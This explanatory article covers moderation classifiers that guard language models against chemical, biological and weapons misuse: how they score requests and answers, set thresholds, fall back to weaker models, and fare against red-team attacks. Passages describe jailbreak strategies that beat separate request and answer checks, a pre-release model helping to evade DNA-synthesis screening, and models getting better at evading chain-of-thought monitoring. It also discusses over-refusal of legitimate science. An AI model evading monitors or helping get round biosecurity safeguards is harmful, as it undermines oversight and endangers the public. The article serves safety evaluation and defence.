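# Moderation filters around language models and how they handle dangerous scientific content

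## What is a moderation layer, and why is science hard for it?

A moderation layer is a set of automated checks that a company runs around a language model, separately from the model. The checks score a user's request, or the answer the model is writing, and stop the exchange if the score indicates danger. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both run such layers on their public systems. Some of the checks look for help with mass-casualty weapons, which specialists group as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). These are the checks a working scientist is most likely to trigger, because much of the knowledge behind such weapons is also used in medicines, vaccines and power stations.

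### The path of one question

Suppose a nursing student asks a chatbot why some vaccines contain a live virus. Any immunology textbook has the answer, but the system can still block the question at several points before the student gets a reply.

Before the user sees any answer, a classifier checks the request. A classifier is a program that scores a text for belonging to a category such as "harmful" or "allowed". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier check that covers both the user's messages and the model's. A small, fast classifier sorts by topic alone, picking out anything to do with biology and chemistry or with cybersecurity. A question about viruses may well count as biology, in which case it goes to a slower model, the "safety reasoner", which places the exchange in a taxonomy of threats and blocks responses in the high-risk part. An explanation of how vaccines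 work falls outside that taxonomy, so it passes.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a different approach, called a fallback, in which the system passes a flagged request to a less capable model. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic redirected almost all biology questions this way, so the student would probably have got an answer from the weaker model.

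The main model may still refuse a request that passes the classifiers, because its developer trained it to refuse certain requests.

If the model does answer, it produces the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the provider can step in before the answer is finished. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" built at Anthropic that first scores the request alone, then scores the growing answer together with the request, a batch of tokens at a time. OpenAI has added a check to the two larger GPT-5.6 models that uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally to produce each token. When the pattern of activations suggests that harmful text may be coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check. It then either blocks the answer or lets it continue, in which case the student would notice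 a short pause at most.

The last check happens after the conversation and applies to the account. OpenAI sends accounts that exceed certain risk thresholds to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human one, and it can restrict or ban them. A single vaccine question would not trigger a review, but repeated attempts to get practical help with something forbidden could.

A model-level refusal is the main model itself declining a request, while a system-level block is a classifier outside the main model stopping the request or the answer. OpenAI's activation check counts as a system-level block, although it takes its input from inside the main model. The two can look much the same to users, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that users experience some classifier blocks as the model refusing a reasonable request. The difference matters to providers partly because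 they can add a classifier without changing the main model. When Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic responded with a new classifier within about two weeks and left the main model in place. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two don't tend to fail on the same requests.

The moderation layer and the model are not fully separate, because a signal from the layer can change what the model will do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company trained GPT-6 Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, so the model itself declines a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

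### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

A handful of terms from statistics describe how well such a filter works. The numbers in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A program that scores a text for belonging to a category | It takes in the vaccine question and rates it for "biological weapons" |
| Score | The number that the classifier returns, usually between 0 and 1 | The vaccine question gets 0.03 |
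| Threshold | The score at which the system acts | With the threshold at 0.5, the vaccine question passes |
| False positive | A harmless request that the system blocks | The vaccine question gets 0.6, and the student has no answer |
| False negative | A harmful request that the system lets through | A request for help with a weapon gets 0.4 and goes to the model |
| Recall | The share of harmful requests that the filter catches | It catches 90 out of 100: recall is 90% |
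| Precision | The share of flagged requests that really are harmful | It flags 200, of which 90 are harmful: precision is 45% |

A moderation score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of harm. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes scores calibrated to reflect how likely a text is to match a category. Older filters did not offer calibrated scores. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined a widely used filter for online comments and found that its developer had normalised the scores against a collection of texts in which exactly half were toxic, a mix unlike any real comment section. Researchers who used the filter chose their own thresholds for each study, often without reporting them.

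One way to choose the threshold is to start from how much refusal users will tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. They then measured how many attacks got through.

Because harmful requests are rare, a filter that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless prompts can still produce mostly false positives. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early OpenAI filter, reports that 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, or 400 in a million. A filter with 90% recall would catch 360 of them. If it also flagged one harmless prompt in every thousand, it would add roughly 1,000 false positives, and its precision would be about 26%, meaning that nearly three in four flags would be wrong.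 Requests for help with a biological weapon are presumably rarer still, so precision would be even lower at the same error rate.

### From comment sections to chatbots

Moderation filters for language models grew out of tools for moderating online comments. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched one such tool, Perspective API, in 2017. It scored short texts for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defined as rude or unreasonable remarks likely to make people leave a discussion. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and its users included the *New York Times*. Developers of language models also used it to remove toxic text from training data and to score their models' output. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* schedules the service to end on December 31, 2026, on the grounds that AI has advanced and fewer people need a standalone tool.

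In August 2022, OpenAI released a free service that developers could use to check text from its language models, described in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The accompanying technical paper lists five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. None was for weapons, chemistry or biology, and calmly worded instructions for making a poison would have fitted badly into any of the five. The service now has more categories and supports images. OpenAI suggests that developers use its results to filter content, send a request for review or act against an account.

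Both of these early filters often reacted to a text's subject rather than to what the text said about it. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. An early version of OpenAI's classifier rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. OpenAI's team partly fixed this with artificial training examples that applied the same negative sentence to a group of people and to an object, such as a black blanket, so that the classifier would learn to react to the combination of group and negative statement. This was possible because the text stated both in ordinary words.

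### Why technical text is different

Most of the harm in an insult or a threat is in the wording, though context still matters. Markov and colleagues point out that "I will kill you" counts as violent under their rules but may be unobjectionable in a novel. The surrounding text often shows that the line comes from a novel.

The harm from a technical answer comes later, from what a reader does with it. A method for growing a virus contains no hostile language, mentions no victim, and reads the same to a vaccine maker as to an attacker. Knowledge that can be used for both good and harm is called dual-use, and Anthropic illustrates it with two cases from medicine.

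Live vaccines are the simpler example. They contain the pathogen itself, normally in a weakened form, so to make them scientists have to grow the organism they want to protect people from. The other example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A filter given only the request to isolate the toxin could not have determined that the work would lead to an ordinary pill.

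Honest users often state their purpose, but Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know about the ambiguity and disguise dangerous tasks as routine research.

How much of science counts as dual-use depends on who defines the term. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, draw on decades of debate among biologists about risky research. They say that scientists can do almost all biological work with minimal risk to society, and that the serious danger is in a few areas that could lead to large-scale harm such as a pandemic. Anthropic uses a much broader definition. In August 2026 it was still treating virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use for Fable 5, and sending requests in those fields to a weaker model. The definitions differ partly because Pannu and colleagues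 were deciding what evaluators should test for, while Anthropic was deciding what people it doesn't know may ask. But a virologist whose own work carries minimal risk still has requests sent to the weaker model.

Danger also depends on uplift, the help that a model gives a malicious user beyond what other sources give. Answering the vaccine question provides none, since a search engine would answer it just as well. Pannu and colleagues also use search engines as their baseline, and cite two small studies from 2023 and 2024 in which people playing attackers did not plan significantly better with a language model than with web search. They cautioned that this might not hold for later models. Anthropic concluded from its own assessments in 2026 that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology.

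The danger of a scientific answer depends largely on what the user intends and what the user could have found out without it. A classifier has only the text, which may not show either.

### The two errors

A science filter can let a dangerous request through or block a harmless one. Anthropic justified its broad biology blocks by arguing that misuse of such a capable model could be catastrophic. Blocking harmless requests does a small amount of harm to each of many people, from nursing students to teams developing drugs.

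OpenAI's tests of its main models, without the outer classifiers, show how the balance between safety and usefulness can shift from one release to the next. GPT-5.4 avoided unsafe answers on 96.1% of the most severe biology prompts but needlessly refused about 30% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, avoided unsafe answers slightly less often, on 94.3% of the severe prompts, but needlessly refused only about 1% of the harmless ones. OpenAI also runs the outer classifiers, and reports that their combined recall is 94.8% on a deliberately difficult set of biology examples.

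SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an outside evaluation, found that the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. This does not contradict OpenAI's 94.8% recall figure, because SecureBio used its own prompts and counted refusals, while OpenAI counted what its monitors flagged. Recall figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test set.

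For any classifier, a lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. A better classifier or a better-trained model can reduce both errors, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in both respects. Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on certain requests that it knows are probably harmless, because they are close to the line between harmless and harmful, a zone it calls a safety margin.

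False negatives are also harder to discover than false positives. A student whose legitimate question is blocked can complain, but an attacker who gets a dangerous answer has good reason to keep quiet. A provider's count of false negatives therefore comes mostly from test prompts and the misuse it happens to detect.

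## Where do the classifiers sit, and what happens when one fires?

A classifier's position determines how much of a conversation it can analyze and how early it can act. A check on the request can stop an exchange before the model writes anything, but it can't take into account what the answer would have contained. A review of the whole account can draw on weeks of messages, though it happens after the answers have been sent. Providers combine several positions because each misses something, and because some checks are too slow or expensive to run on everything.

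### On the request

Blocking a request leaks nothing, because the model has not answered yet. Checking at this stage also takes the least compute, since most requests are short and the classifier runs once per message. The main model can start work during the check, so a fast classifier need not add a noticeable delay.

The drawback is that the classifier has to predict the model's answer. A question about how a toxin acts in the body might lead to a textbook paragraph or a far more detailed answer, and the wording often doesn't indicate which.

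Systems that act on the user's behalf are harder to moderate because much of the text that reaches the model doesn't come from the user. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse websites, run code and open connected files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes checks in every turn of a conversation, covering the user's message, the model's calls to outside tools and the final output.

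### On the answer, and on both together

A classifier on the answer checks the actual content. The provider must choose between holding the answer back until the check is complete and showing it as the model writes. Suppose an answer of 600 tokens takes ten seconds to write (the numbers are invented). If the system holds it back, the user sees nothing for ten seconds. If the system shows the text at once and runs the classifier every 50 tokens, the user barely waits, but the classifier runs twelve times instead of once, and up to 50 tokens of harmful text can reach the screen before the system blocks the answer.

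ChatGPT agent displays a running summary of what it is doing, and OpenAI acknowledged that prohibited biological content might appear there briefly even if the system then blocked the final answer. The company judged that these summaries were unlikely to contain enough detail to be dangerous.

An answer can be hard to interpret without the request. "Yes, the second one, but for longer" could be about baking bread or growing bacteria. Anthropic's exchange classifier therefore scores the request together with the answer as it is generated, although this means processing more text in each check.

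Even an exchange classifier can miss a project that someone has split into innocent-looking pieces over many sessions. OpenAI considered this risk low for ChatGPT agent, based on an experiment in which people trained in science, but not in biology, took hour-long quizzes on two biological weapons agents, with and without the system. Using the system made no large difference to their scores. This evidence is weak because an hour-long quiz does not test what someone could piece together over several weeks, and OpenAI designed the experiment to detect only large effects.

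### Inside the main model

A classifier that takes the main model's activations as input needs little extra computing, because the model computes them anyway. It can also raise an alarm before the model writes the harmful part of an answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has the same pause-and-check arrangement as GPT-5.6. A false alarm therefore only delays the answer, unless the separate check makes the same mistake.

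Most of the effort goes into development, because activation patterns differ from one model to the next and OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers again for each model. A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't use the method, because it has no access to the activations.

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is another source of early evidence. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours attacking ChatGPT agent's biology safeguards. According to OpenAI, the group found that monitoring the reasoning as well as the final output was more robust, since the reasoning can show what the model is trying to do with a query. But FAR.AI also warned that the system relied so heavily on monitoring the reasoning that this could become a single point of failure.

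Later findings give that warning some support. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. In November 2026 the company reported that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's review of its safety documentation, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). These findings concern misbehaviour by the model itself, not users asking about biology, but a misuse monitor that relied on the chain of thought would presumably have the same weakness.

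### Across an account

OpenAI expects that anyone trying to build a biological weapon with a chatbot would have to keep asking it questions for weeks or months. If so, the account's history would contain evidence that no single message contains. Reviewing that history doesn't delay answers, and expensive human review is needed only for the few accounts that automated checks flag.

By the time a user is banned, they already have the answers. They can also open another account, though OpenAI says it takes measures to prevent this. A single business account may belong to an app with thousands of users. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole app.

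OpenAI tested its account reviews on the specialists it had recruited to attack ChatGPT agent. It fed two days of their traffic into the review system, which placed every active attacker in the high-risk queue, and staff then banned the accounts. The specialists had been assigned to seek dangerous material, so they asked for it intensively. An attacker who asked one careful question a week would be much harder to spot.

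Some monitoring falls between instant blocking and later review. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a separate monitor alongside the model's work to detect when the model acts outside its instructions. The monitor doesn't delay the work, but it can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes, and says that running it takes significant computing power.

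### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI has used its two-tier check since at least the launch of ChatGPT agent. With the small topic classifier, the company avoids the delay and cost of running a large, thorough model on every message.

In the ChatGPT agent version, the topic classifier picked out biology alone. The second stage, a reasoning monitor that works through a problem before giving a verdict, used a written taxonomy of biological threats, whose most important categories were these:

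- **Biological weaponization** covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- **High-risk dual-use biology** covers help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, growing or deploying an agent that can reproduce itself, such as a virus.
- **Low-risk dual-use biology** covers general explanations that would not enable anyone to carry out an experiment.

The taxonomy classifies help by what it makes possible, regardless of the user's purpose. OpenAI states that the high-risk category can include work on vaccines and medicines. The monitor was meant to separate weaponization and high-risk help from all other biology, so a vaccine developer who asked a detailed question could expect to be blocked.

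OpenAI published these results for the two parts:

| Part | What it has to tell apart | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology from all other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization and high-risk help from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Wrongly flagging a message has different consequences in the two rows. When the topic classifier does it, the reasoning monitor checks the message unnecessarily and the user gets an answer as usual. OpenAI could therefore set a low threshold, and chose one that would catch at least 95% of biology messages. If 3% of a million messages were about biology, an invented share, the figures in the table imply that about 39,000 messages would go to the reasoning monitor. Roughly a quarter of those would not be about biology, but the large model would not have to process the other 961,000.

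When the reasoning monitor wrongly flags a message, a user loses a legitimate answer. Its precision in OpenAI's test was 64.7%, so more than a third of its flags were wrong. But OpenAI deliberately tested it on hard material, namely attacks that had beaten an earlier version and borderline cases that biologists had labelled by hand. Ordinary traffic contains many more easy cases and far fewer dangerous ones, so the table does not show the monitor's precision in ordinary use.

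Anything the topic classifier misses never reaches the reasoning monitor, so the recall of the whole system cannot exceed the classifier's 96%. Multiplying the recall of the two stages gives about 80%, but this is only a rough estimate because OpenAI measured the topic classifier on a sample resembling everyday traffic and the monitor on the hard set. The 94.8% recall reported for GPT-5.6 covers the whole system, though not necessarily on the same examples.

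The GPT-6 Astra version, from September 2026, keeps the two stages and applies them to all conversations. Several topic classifiers now run in parallel, some on activations, and a flag from any one sends the conversation to the second stage. This should raise recall but also give the large model more work. The reasoning monitor is a specially trained model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model (a language model trained to act as a classifier) that OpenAI has published. In offline tests, it performed about as well as GPT-5.5's monitor.

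OpenAI's monitor is also stricter than the main model. It blocks some dual-use help that the model's training would allow, such as help troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. This is practical because a company can easily relax a rule in the outer layer for a particular customer, whereas a rule trained into the model applies to everyone who uses it. OpenAI's program for vetted biology organisations allows them some of this dual-use help, while the monitoring and the blocks on the most dangerous categories stay in place.

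The two later releases build on this approach. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes a combination of system safeguards and trust-based access for GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI tests on medicinal chemistry, genomics and other life-science research. The main reported change in GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, was to the models themselves. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model or its filters fail. The outer classifiers remained in use, since an outside evaluator encountered their blocks in every production version it tested.

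### What the user gets

Once a classifier has fired, the system can respond in several ways, some of which cost an honest user much less than others.

| Response | What the user gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A message declining to help | An honest user leaves with nothing |
| Cutting off the answer | Part of an answer, then a stop | Some harmful text may already be on the screen |
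| Fallback | An answer from a less capable model | The help is worse where the task is hardest |
| Safe completion | A general answer without working detail | A specialist may find it useless |
| Warning or notice | A message about the rules, or a suggestion to apply for trusted access | It does not stop a determined user |
| Account restriction or suspension | Tighter filters, or no service | It also affects the user's harmless work |

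Fallback can reduce risk because the danger of an answer depends partly on the ability of the model that writes it. If a new model can give an attacker significant uplift and an older one can't, the older model can answer the same question at lower risk. The nursing student with the vaccine question loses almost nothing, since both models know basic immunology, but a chemist with a difficult design problem loses much more because the two models differ most on such problems.

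A false positive is less disruptive when a weaker model answers the request than when the request is refused, so a provider using a fallback can set a lower threshold. Anthropic's launch settings for Fable 5 were very broad, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company later cut the biology blocks by about 85%. The weaker model still needs its own safeguards because it receives the requests that looked suspicious.

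A classifier can block text or send a request elsewhere, but it can't write a better answer, so safe completions have to come from the main model's training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weaponization and never to give detailed, practical help on dual-use topics, though it could still explain those topics at a high level. For example, someone who asks why a certain virus is difficult to grow might get the general reasons but no protocol.

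In OpenAI's tests without the outer classifiers, GPT-6 Astra responded more safely to dual-use biology prompts than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated its responses safe on 97.0% of these prompts, up from 91.1%, and on 99.8% of the most severe ones, up from 94.3%. Needless refusals of harmless biology prompts doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI reports both safer responses and fewer needless refusals for the model as a whole, but in biology only safety improved.

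OpenAI's safe-completion score counts any response that OpenAI's policies allow. A flat refusal passes as easily as a careful summary, so a high score does not show that the answers were useful. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, a set of 542 biology prompts, treats an answer with no real substance as a "soft refusal", which counts against the model if the question was harmless.

Safe completions also make it harder to measure what a model knows. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% when OpenAI marked its answers as written, and 90% when the company counted every refusal and safe completion as correct. The model's actual knowledge presumably lies between the two.

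GPT-6 Astra's refusal boundary is adjustable, so a user whose account has raised suspicion may get a vaguer answer than a colleague who asks the same question. OpenAI has other measures short of a ban, including closer monitoring, stricter blocking and the loss of advanced biology features. It calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where so much work is dual-use.

### Why keep several layers?

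Outer checks add expense and false positives, but they can catch unsafe responses that the main model lets through. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on prompts that experienced testers with doctorates in relevant fields had written to extract dangerous biology from it. The model alone responded safely 87.9% of the time, and the other 12.1% would have got through without the outer checks.

If the two-stage monitor stopped 80% of those, by the rough estimate above, about 2.4% of the prompts would still succeed. This assumes the layers fail independently, which they probably don't. A request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the monitor, and an attacker can keep trying until one gets past both.

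Outside tests of ChatGPT agent gave mixed evidence on this. FAR.AI found three weaknesses, each of which got past some layers but not all. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with privileged access to the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's written policies, found seven universal attacks, which work across many harmful questions. All seven also worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched them before release.

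OpenAI doesn't expect any layer to work every time. It is less concerned about a single answer getting past one defence, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with problems at many different steps. If so, a filter that stops most attempts can still do a lot of good, particularly if the failed attempts draw attention to the account. This reasoning is plausible for a novice, but it is less reassuring for an expert who is stuck on one step and needs only one good answer.

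SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence for keeping a strong inner layer. One of its tests measures whether an AI agent will help someone evade DNA-synthesis screening, the checks that companies making DNA to order use to detect requests for dangerous sequences. OpenAI supplied versions of the model with different safeguards so SecureBio could see what each layer contributed.

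| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards in the model or around it | 0% |
| Early version, outer biology classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, outer biology classifiers off | 100% |
| All three production configurations | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models, tested before release with their outer classifiers off, had refused every request in this test. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio did not consider this a sufficient safeguard, because the same help could apply to a harmful sequence.

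The model was also capable of the task. The version without safeguards scored 69.8% on it, close to GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026 and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6 and released the model to the public on November 17.

An ordinary user would not have noticed the fault, because the outer classifiers blocked every request to the production versions throughout the assessment. A test of the finished product alone would also have missed it, and the model could have gone on sale with almost no protection of its own against this kind of request. SecureBio argues that this would have mattered because an attacker might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, or a provider might switch them off for trusted customers.

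The result covers only one kind of request, and a 100% refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts doesn't show how the model would respond to prompts written to get around the fix.

The outer layer can change just as much, including after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models already on the market. When the group retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of hazardous prompts refused had risen from 46% to 74%. All the refusals in the first test were soft ones from the model, but almost all in the second were blocks by a classifier, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter.

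Models can also become less restrictive. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of hazardous prompts in early October 2026 and about 80% a month later, a drop SecureBio traced to fewer classifier blocks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign and close-to-boundary prompts on October 29 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing nearly all the hazardous ones.

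## How is a classifier taught to recognise dangerous science?

A classifier learns from examples labelled "harmful" or "allowed". Real requests for help with a chemical weapon are presumably too rare to provide many examples, so Anthropic uses language models to write them, following a list of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, which Anthropic has used on released models since May 2025. Cunningham and colleagues describe the design that followed in 2026, which needs less computation.

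### From written rules to examples

The rules form a "constitution", a document in ordinary language that lists allowed and forbidden kinds of content. In the version for chemical weapons, the allowed list includes common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. Anthropic's announcement of the method (2025) gives the example that the rules permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

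Sharma and colleagues found that the allowed list was essential for limiting wrongful refusals. If a classifier saw only harmful examples of chemistry, it could learn to flag chemistry in general, much as the early comment filters learned to flag mentions of particular groups.

Anthropic next turns the rules into examples. A "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes requests that cover every category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Because it still sometimes refuses, another model removes any refusals.

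Examples written this way tend to sound alike, and a classifier trained on them could learn the style instead of the content. Software therefore makes many versions of each example, some translated into other languages, some paraphrased, and some written in the style of known jailbreaks. These versions keep the original label because the meaning stays the same. Anthropic also has a model generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones and adds those to the training data.

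Finally, Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless requests and answers so the classifier also learns what ordinary use looks like. Contractors supplied this material for the 2025 classifiers, and none of it came from customers' conversations.

A company can adapt such a classifier quickly, because it only has to edit the rules, generate new examples and train again. Anthropic rewrote its biology constitution in August 2026 as part of the loosening of Fable 5's filters that Constantin reported. The weakness of the approach is that the harmless chemistry questions a model generates may differ from those a chemist would ask. Cunningham and colleagues list likely improvements, including training data closer to real traffic and examples that target the exact line between allowed and forbidden content.

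### Training and the choice of threshold

The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Both were existing language models that Anthropic had fine-tuned, or trained further, for this one task. Anthropic had first tried giving an ordinary model written instructions to act as a filter. In later tests the fine-tuned classifiers stopped more attacks than instructed models did, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run.

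The request classifier scores the whole request once. The answer classifier produces a new score at every token, estimating the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer if any score passes the threshold, so the decision depends on the highest score so far. The system can't undo the stop, even if the rest of the answer would have been harmless.

Sharma and colleagues built this into the training. If *p*ₜ is the score at token *t*, the classifier trains on a blend:

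(1 − ω) × *p*ₜ + ω × max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ)

The number ω starts at 0, so at first the classifier learns from the score at each token separately. Over the first three-quarters of training, ω rises to 1, and after that only the highest score so far counts. Using only the highest score from the beginning would make training unstable, because the classifier would learn from just one token at a time.

The last choice is the threshold, and with two classifiers there are two to set. The researchers tried many combinations and kept the one that stopped the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives:

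- On conversations of several turns from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot use, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate.
- On single requests from WildChat, the system could wrongly refuse at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, the classifiers could add at most 5 points.

None of the limits applied specifically to scientific questions. According to the paper, false positives rose more noticeably for chemistry than for traffic in general.

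Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting all improved the results. A company can therefore make a classifier somewhat more accurate by using more computing power, which is one reason the later work concentrated on computing costs.

### The 2025 results

Anthropic tested two versions of the system, and the best-known figures come from different ones.

Human experts attacked an early prototype meant to block CBRN material. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why the total is usually given as "over 3,000 hours". Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the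 detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports when the researchers required detail similar to the unprotected model's.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A filter that strict will stop many attacks simply because it blocks so much, so the result showed that the approach could work, but not that it could work without refusing too much ordinary traffic.

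The later version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. It targeted only chemical weapons, and the researchers tested it with thousands of machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the success rate of these attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They required 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals, too few to be statistically significant.

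The breadth of the rules affects how often a classifier wrongly refuses users. When the researchers applied the same improved method to the broader CBRN constitution, the resulting classifier wrongly refused about 1.74% of production traffic, more than four times the increase for chemical weapons alone.

The 86% figure also depends on the attacks chosen. The researchers had kept only prompts that drew harmful answers from a helpful-only model. In a sample of prompts from the human testers, only about 14% succeeded against a safety-trained model without classifiers, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters. Adding the request classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Both test sets show a large improvement, but neither baseline is the success rate of a typical attacker.

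In February 2025 Anthropic opened a system of this kind to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, and 339 people got past the first question. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

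According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers contained fewer of the expected technical details than answers from an unprotected model. But participants could move on as soon as an answer passed, so they had little reason to add more detail.

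The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could normally have investigated the most persistent accounts and fixed the weaknesses they exposed.

### Why separate checks failed

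The 2025 design scored requests and answers separately, so neither classifier had the whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers learned to exploit this. Some requests looked harmless until the model began to answer them, and some answers looked harmless without the request.

The researchers compared designs by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that extracted answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on a system with separate classifiers. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

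Such attacks often make the model less capable. When the researchers applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker would therefore get less reliable advice, though the difference between the two suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

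The researchers addressed this weakness with the exchange classifier. It needed no special training, because the existing request classifier worked well when they gave it the answer along with the request. Testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in about 226,000 attempts, less than half the previous rate. One of the two worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find.

The comparison is imperfect because the older system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer one protected Claude Opus 4. The researchers argue that this matters little, since earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run because a larger model had to process every answer.

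### A cheap first stage

To reduce the computation the exchange classifier requires, Cunningham and colleagues use a cascade, in which a smaller classifier checks exchanges first and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier.

OpenAI's two-tier monitor saves compute in the same way, but its first stage sorts by topic, so a routine question about cell biology goes on to the second model, which takes more compute to run. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of an attack and can let the same question through immediately.

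If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one, which is about a third of the size, uses about 0.33. The small classifier checks every exchange and sends about 10% of them to the large one, which adds 0.10. The total is 0.43 units, less than half the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. With newer models and more efficient software as well, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier.

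Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 attempts on the cascade, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone, but they found them faster, in 33 hours on average. None of these attacks produced fully detailed answers to all eight questions. However, expert testers outside Anthropic's bounty program found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty program that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

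In the estimate above, the small classifier accounts for 77% of the total cost because it runs on every exchange. Any further large saving had to come from that classifier.

### Linear probes

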